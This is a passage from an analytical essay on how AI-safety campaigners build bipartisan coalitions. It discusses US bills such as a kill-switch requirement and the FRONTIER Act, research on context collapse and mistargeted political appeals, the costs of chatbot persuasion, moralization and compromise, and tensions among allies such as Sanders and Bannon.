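| "Kill switch" bill | Nathaniel Moran (R) and Ted Lieu (D) | Make companies include an off switch that a human can use |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Pat Harrigan (R) and George Whitesides (D) | Monitor how well AI can carry out AI research |

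None of these would prohibit superintelligence, though they overlap with the declaration's clauses on off switches, oversight and self-improvement. The declaration probably did little to bring them about. Solender links the burst of activity in September to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote.

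The FRONTIER Act shows how a coalition can shrink once there is a bill to argue about. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. House Democrats rejected that draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, civil-society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Opposition from many sides can stop a bill, as the mixed alliance of 2025 did with the ban on state AI laws.

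Seven weeks later the pair introduced the more limited act with four co-sponsors. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to justify each order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and it would have no other power to restrict a model on those grounds. Because the act limits the emergency power it creates, people who fear AI have a reason to support it, and so do people who worry about how officials would use that power.

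In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the dispute was over who would run the safety tests, a question that signers of open letters had not had to settle.

Twenty-six House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November to refine and endorse such bills. Whitesides, one of its chairs, named "loss of control over advanced systems" among the caucus's concerns. Seven members are Republicans. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, calls this surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats who take control in January will still need Republican senators to pass one.

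## What happens when audiences hear each other's messages

A campaign that writes one warning for conservatives and another for progressives depends on each group hearing mainly its own. Media researchers use the term "context collapse" for when a message meant for one audience also reaches others. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, studied it on Twitter, where a user's friends, parents and employer may all read the same post. The problem is older than social media. Marwick and boyd retell the case of Stokely Carmichael, a Black Power leader of the 1960s, who spoke in one style to black audiences and another to white ones. On television he had to choose one, and he alienated white viewers by keeping the style he used with black audiences.

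People who warn about AI want publicity, so their speeches usually end up online. Journalists also have a reason to pick out the most divisive passages. García-Jimeno and Yildirim (2024), in *Persuasion and Dissuasion in Political Campaigns*, studied newspaper coverage of American Senate races from 1980 to 2012. They concluded that newspapers preferred to report what candidates said to their core supporters, which the candidates would rather have kept quiet, and that this coverage lost the candidates swing voters. The conclusion depends partly on a model that assumes such reports are worth more to newspapers. Still, a reporter at Geoffrey Miller's talk to conservatives would probably have been quicker to quote his comparison of AI to immigrants than his call for treaties.

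### How much leakage tailoring can survive

In the invented example of two equal groups, tailoring raised support by 3.5 points on average, and message 1 alone raised it by 3. If a share r of each group sees the other group's message instead of its own, support among those people ends up 2 points lower on average than if they had seen the right one (3 points lower in group A and 1 in group B).

Average effect = 3.5 − 2r

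Tailoring has no advantage over message 1 once r reaches 25%, just as it had none when the campaigner misjudged a quarter of the audience. That threshold is the gain from tailoring (0.5 points) divided by the loss from the wrong message (2 points).

If the wrong message also reduces trust in the campaign, as well as being less persuasive, and this lowers support by another 2 points among the people who see it, the average becomes 3.5 − 4r and the threshold falls to 12.5%. Many people would see both versions, which may be worse. If noticing the difference reduced a person's support by 5 points, tailoring would lose its advantage once 10% of people had noticed.

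Campaigns can come close to such rates before anybody shares a post. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note* reports political scientist Eitan Hersh's estimate that 25% of the people campaigns target as Latino don't identify as Latino. Hersh, who is married and Jewish, looked himself up in a campaign database and found that he was listed as an unmarried Protestant.

### Experiments with mistargeted appeals

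Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, tested what happens when outsiders hear an appeal to a particular group. In October 2010 they described a fictional congressional candidate to 2,500 Americans, randomly making him a Democrat or a Republican who promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. People then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100. The researchers left out the third or so who weren't sure.

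The candidate's average rating was about 50 when he promised to help the middle class and usually about 30 when he promised to help a narrower group. Latinos and union members didn't clearly prefer the promise aimed at them. The exception was a Republican who promised to work for religious conservatives. Born-again Christians rated him about 23 points higher than when he promised to work for the middle class, while other people rated him about 30 points lower. Since born-again Christians were 32% of the sample, the loss would cancel his gain among them once about 36% of everyone else heard the promise.

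*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) concluded that mistargeted voters punish candidates enough to cancel the gains from targeting. The penalty for a warning about AI is probably smaller, because a candidate who promises to work for unions implies that other people will come second, whereas someone who warns about AI in religious language is asking for a law that would protect everybody. Coppock's experiments, in which arguments written for one side didn't push the other side away, are closer to that case. But the penalty can still occur, as when liberals supported medical AI less after reading a purity argument.

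There is less evidence about how people react when they catch a speaker saying different things to different audiences. In *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, Kang (2024) showed 1,137 American adults various combinations of a fictional Senate candidate's emails and television ads, which were based on a real campaign's material. People judged the candidate differently depending on which messages they saw, and messages meant for other voters could help or hurt him. No experiment appears to have shown people a campaign's conservative and progressive warnings about AI side by side.

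### The dislike of being persuaded

Even people who receive the version meant for them may resent it if they recognise the tailoring. Gahn (2024), in *How Much Tailoring Is too Much?*, asked 3,217 German voters to rate campaign messages tailored to them to varying degrees. They liked moderate tailoring but disliked messages that fitted them very closely, whether or not the message included a statement that personal data had been used. Men reacted especially badly to ads tailored to their gender.

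In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people judge a campaign's approach before it makes any argument. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them, then described a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. They randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether it used a human or an AI chatbot. The table shows the differences on seven-point scales.

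| | Persuading, not informing (US, UK) | Chatbot, not human (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| Is acceptable | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30, −0.31 | −0.44, −0.31 |
| Makes me avoid campaigns in future | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
| Makes me think worse of the organisation | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (could be chance), −0.23 | +0.02, −0.03 (both could be chance) |

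The penalty for using a chatbot to persuade people was no larger than the sum of the penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade, and in Britain it was sometimes smaller. But people who already thought AI was risky reacted more strongly against the chatbot, so a group that used chatbots to tailor its warnings about AI would annoy the people most likely to support it.

Participants in the study only imagined talking to a campaign, and it was always one on the other side. The penalties also don't necessarily stop a message from working. In Carrella and colleagues' experiments, personality-matched ads kept their advantage even when a pop-up revealed the targeting. The penalties may instead damage the organisation's reputation, which a test of a single message would miss.

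### The dispute over Miller's wording

Miller posted his talk online, where people who work on AI safety argued about it. One commenter pointed out that Miller had said he didn't want AI to become a partisan issue, then presented it as a project of the left. Liberals who heard that AI would serve their side might start defending it, or even try to build it that way. Miller replied that he was looking for arguments that appeal about equally to people with different values. He had talked to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and might talk to liberals about inequality.

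His reply defends the choice of marriage as a subject well, but the commenter had objected instead to naming liberals as the enemy. The commenter suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about people forming delusional attachments to flattering chatbots. That version appeals to the same value, and a liberal could read it without taking offence.

The prediction that liberals would rally to AI is more doubtful. Coppock's results count against it, but they don't cover party cues, and calling AI a left-wing project is close to a party cue. Democrats were also more worried about AI in March 2026 than in April 2025, so Miller's talk did no visible harm. The risk would be greater if prominent conservatives repeated that charge for years.

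The commenter also doubted Miller's claim that the big AI companies want people's closest relationships to be with AI, because several of them train their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play. Another reader replied that Meta's plans did fit the description. An audience that already dislikes the companies may accept an exaggeration, but someone outside that audience will probably check it.

### Moral language and compromise

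Miller thinks laws and treaties will come too slowly, so he wants people to treat building superintelligence as shameful. When he proposed stigmatising anyone associated with it, another commenter objected that this would include people trying to stop it. Miller largely agreed, and said he didn't object to people who build self-driving cars or other narrow AI.

Stigma might discourage talented people from joining the leading companies, but people who see an issue in moral terms may also become unwilling to bargain over it. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports that most participants in two studies didn't oppose the uses of AI they were asked about, but most of those who did said they would still oppose AI if it proved beneficial. The researchers add, in a summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*The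 moralization of artificial intelligence*, 2026), that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. That is a correlation, and the uses they studied included art and romantic companions, not superintelligence.

An experiment by Rabia Kodapanakkal, Mark Brandt and colleagues (2022) gives better evidence about campaigns. They showed Americans moral or non-moral arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral ones also made them less willing to compromise. Moral reframing could therefore persuade conservatives to support AI safety but also make them less willing to accept any bill that Congress might pass.

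Whether refusing to compromise is bad depends on the bill. Someone who believes nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence might reject the FRONTIER Act because it lets companies continue under national rules. If the act's emergency power would stop a dangerous model, that refusal could be a serious mistake. If nobody can make superintelligence safe, holding out for a ban makes more sense. Refusing to trade other people's lives for benefits isn't irrational either. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a non-negotiable position on AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what people know about the technology.

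### Strain inside coalitions

Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper noted that these new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They don't share its policies either. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, described the two men's proposals as far apart, though they appeared at the same event.

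A bill can force allies to support each other's unrelated goals. The data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 would last until Congress had made AI safe, shared out its economic gains and stopped it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes the commentator Nat Purser, who called it a "progressive policy grab bag" that used one unwieldy solution for many different problems. A Republican who voted for it out of fear of losing control of AI would also be voting for redistribution.

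Partners can also embarrass each other. Miller's talk listed "rationalists" among the groups trying to destroy religion, although that community produced much of the early work on AI risk, and a reader asked how this could help build an alliance. A Democrat who appears beside Amy Kremer can expect questions about the rally she helped organise before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and a Republican who appears beside Sanders can expect questions about socialism. Separate campaigns for the same law would reduce this risk, but they would also lose the evidence of agreement that makes a coalition valuable.

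Anton Leicht worries that a movement will face pressure to drop extinction risk in favour of more popular complaints. Humans First began by asking the government to inspect advanced models, and within months it was protesting against data centres. An organisation that recruits people angry about electricity bills will lose those members if it stops working on the issue.

Sanders moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026 he put the danger to humanity last on his list, and in September he opened with it. The Hugging Face incident had given him a concrete story in between, so campaigners may find it easier to keep the catastrophe claim when the news supports it.

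### A core that every audience could read

The usual remedy is for a campaign to write down core claims and demands that it would show to anybody, then vary only the emphasis. The core might be the evidence that developers can't reliably control advanced AI, the possible consequences, and the law the campaign wants. A speaker at a church could begin with stewardship and a speaker at a union meeting with consent, but both would then present the same core. The campaign could publish every version on one web page so that nobody could later claim to have exposed a secret one.

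This fits Gahn's finding that voters like moderate tailoring, and Hersh and Schaffner's conclusion that voters prefer appeals to broad principles and shared benefits. It also makes leakage less damaging, because a reader who gets the wrong version still gets the main argument. But the more alike the versions are, the less the campaign gains from having several, and at some point it might as well use one.

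A speaker can also hide the emphasis inside a single text. Marwick and boyd describe how George W. Bush included references to hymns and Bible verses in his speeches that evangelicals recognised and other listeners hardly noticed. The phrase "for such a time as this" in the 2025 letter to Trump works similarly. A harmless allusion carries little risk, but using coded wording to promise believers something that other readers couldn't see would defeat the purpose of a core.

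Writing for everybody can also lead writers to leave out contentious claims. Marwick and boyd found that some Twitter users imagined their most easily offended reader and avoided any subject that might upset that person. A coalition that lets every partner remove whatever makes its members uncomfortable could easily drop extinction, or the ban on superintelligence, from its message before it drops child safety. To prevent this, the partners would have to agree at the start on which claims nobody may remove, and accept that some groups will then refuse to join.

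Vague wording may also stop working as people care more about AI. *Too Important to Ignore?* (2022), a conference paper, argues from a survey experiment that voters assume an ambiguous politician agrees with them when an issue matters little to them, but punish the ambiguity when it matters a lot. A core that calls only for "safe AI" could therefore lose support just as AI becomes important enough for Congress to act. A more precise core would keep more of those voters' support, but Sanders and Bannon could not both sign it if it said whether to negotiate with China.
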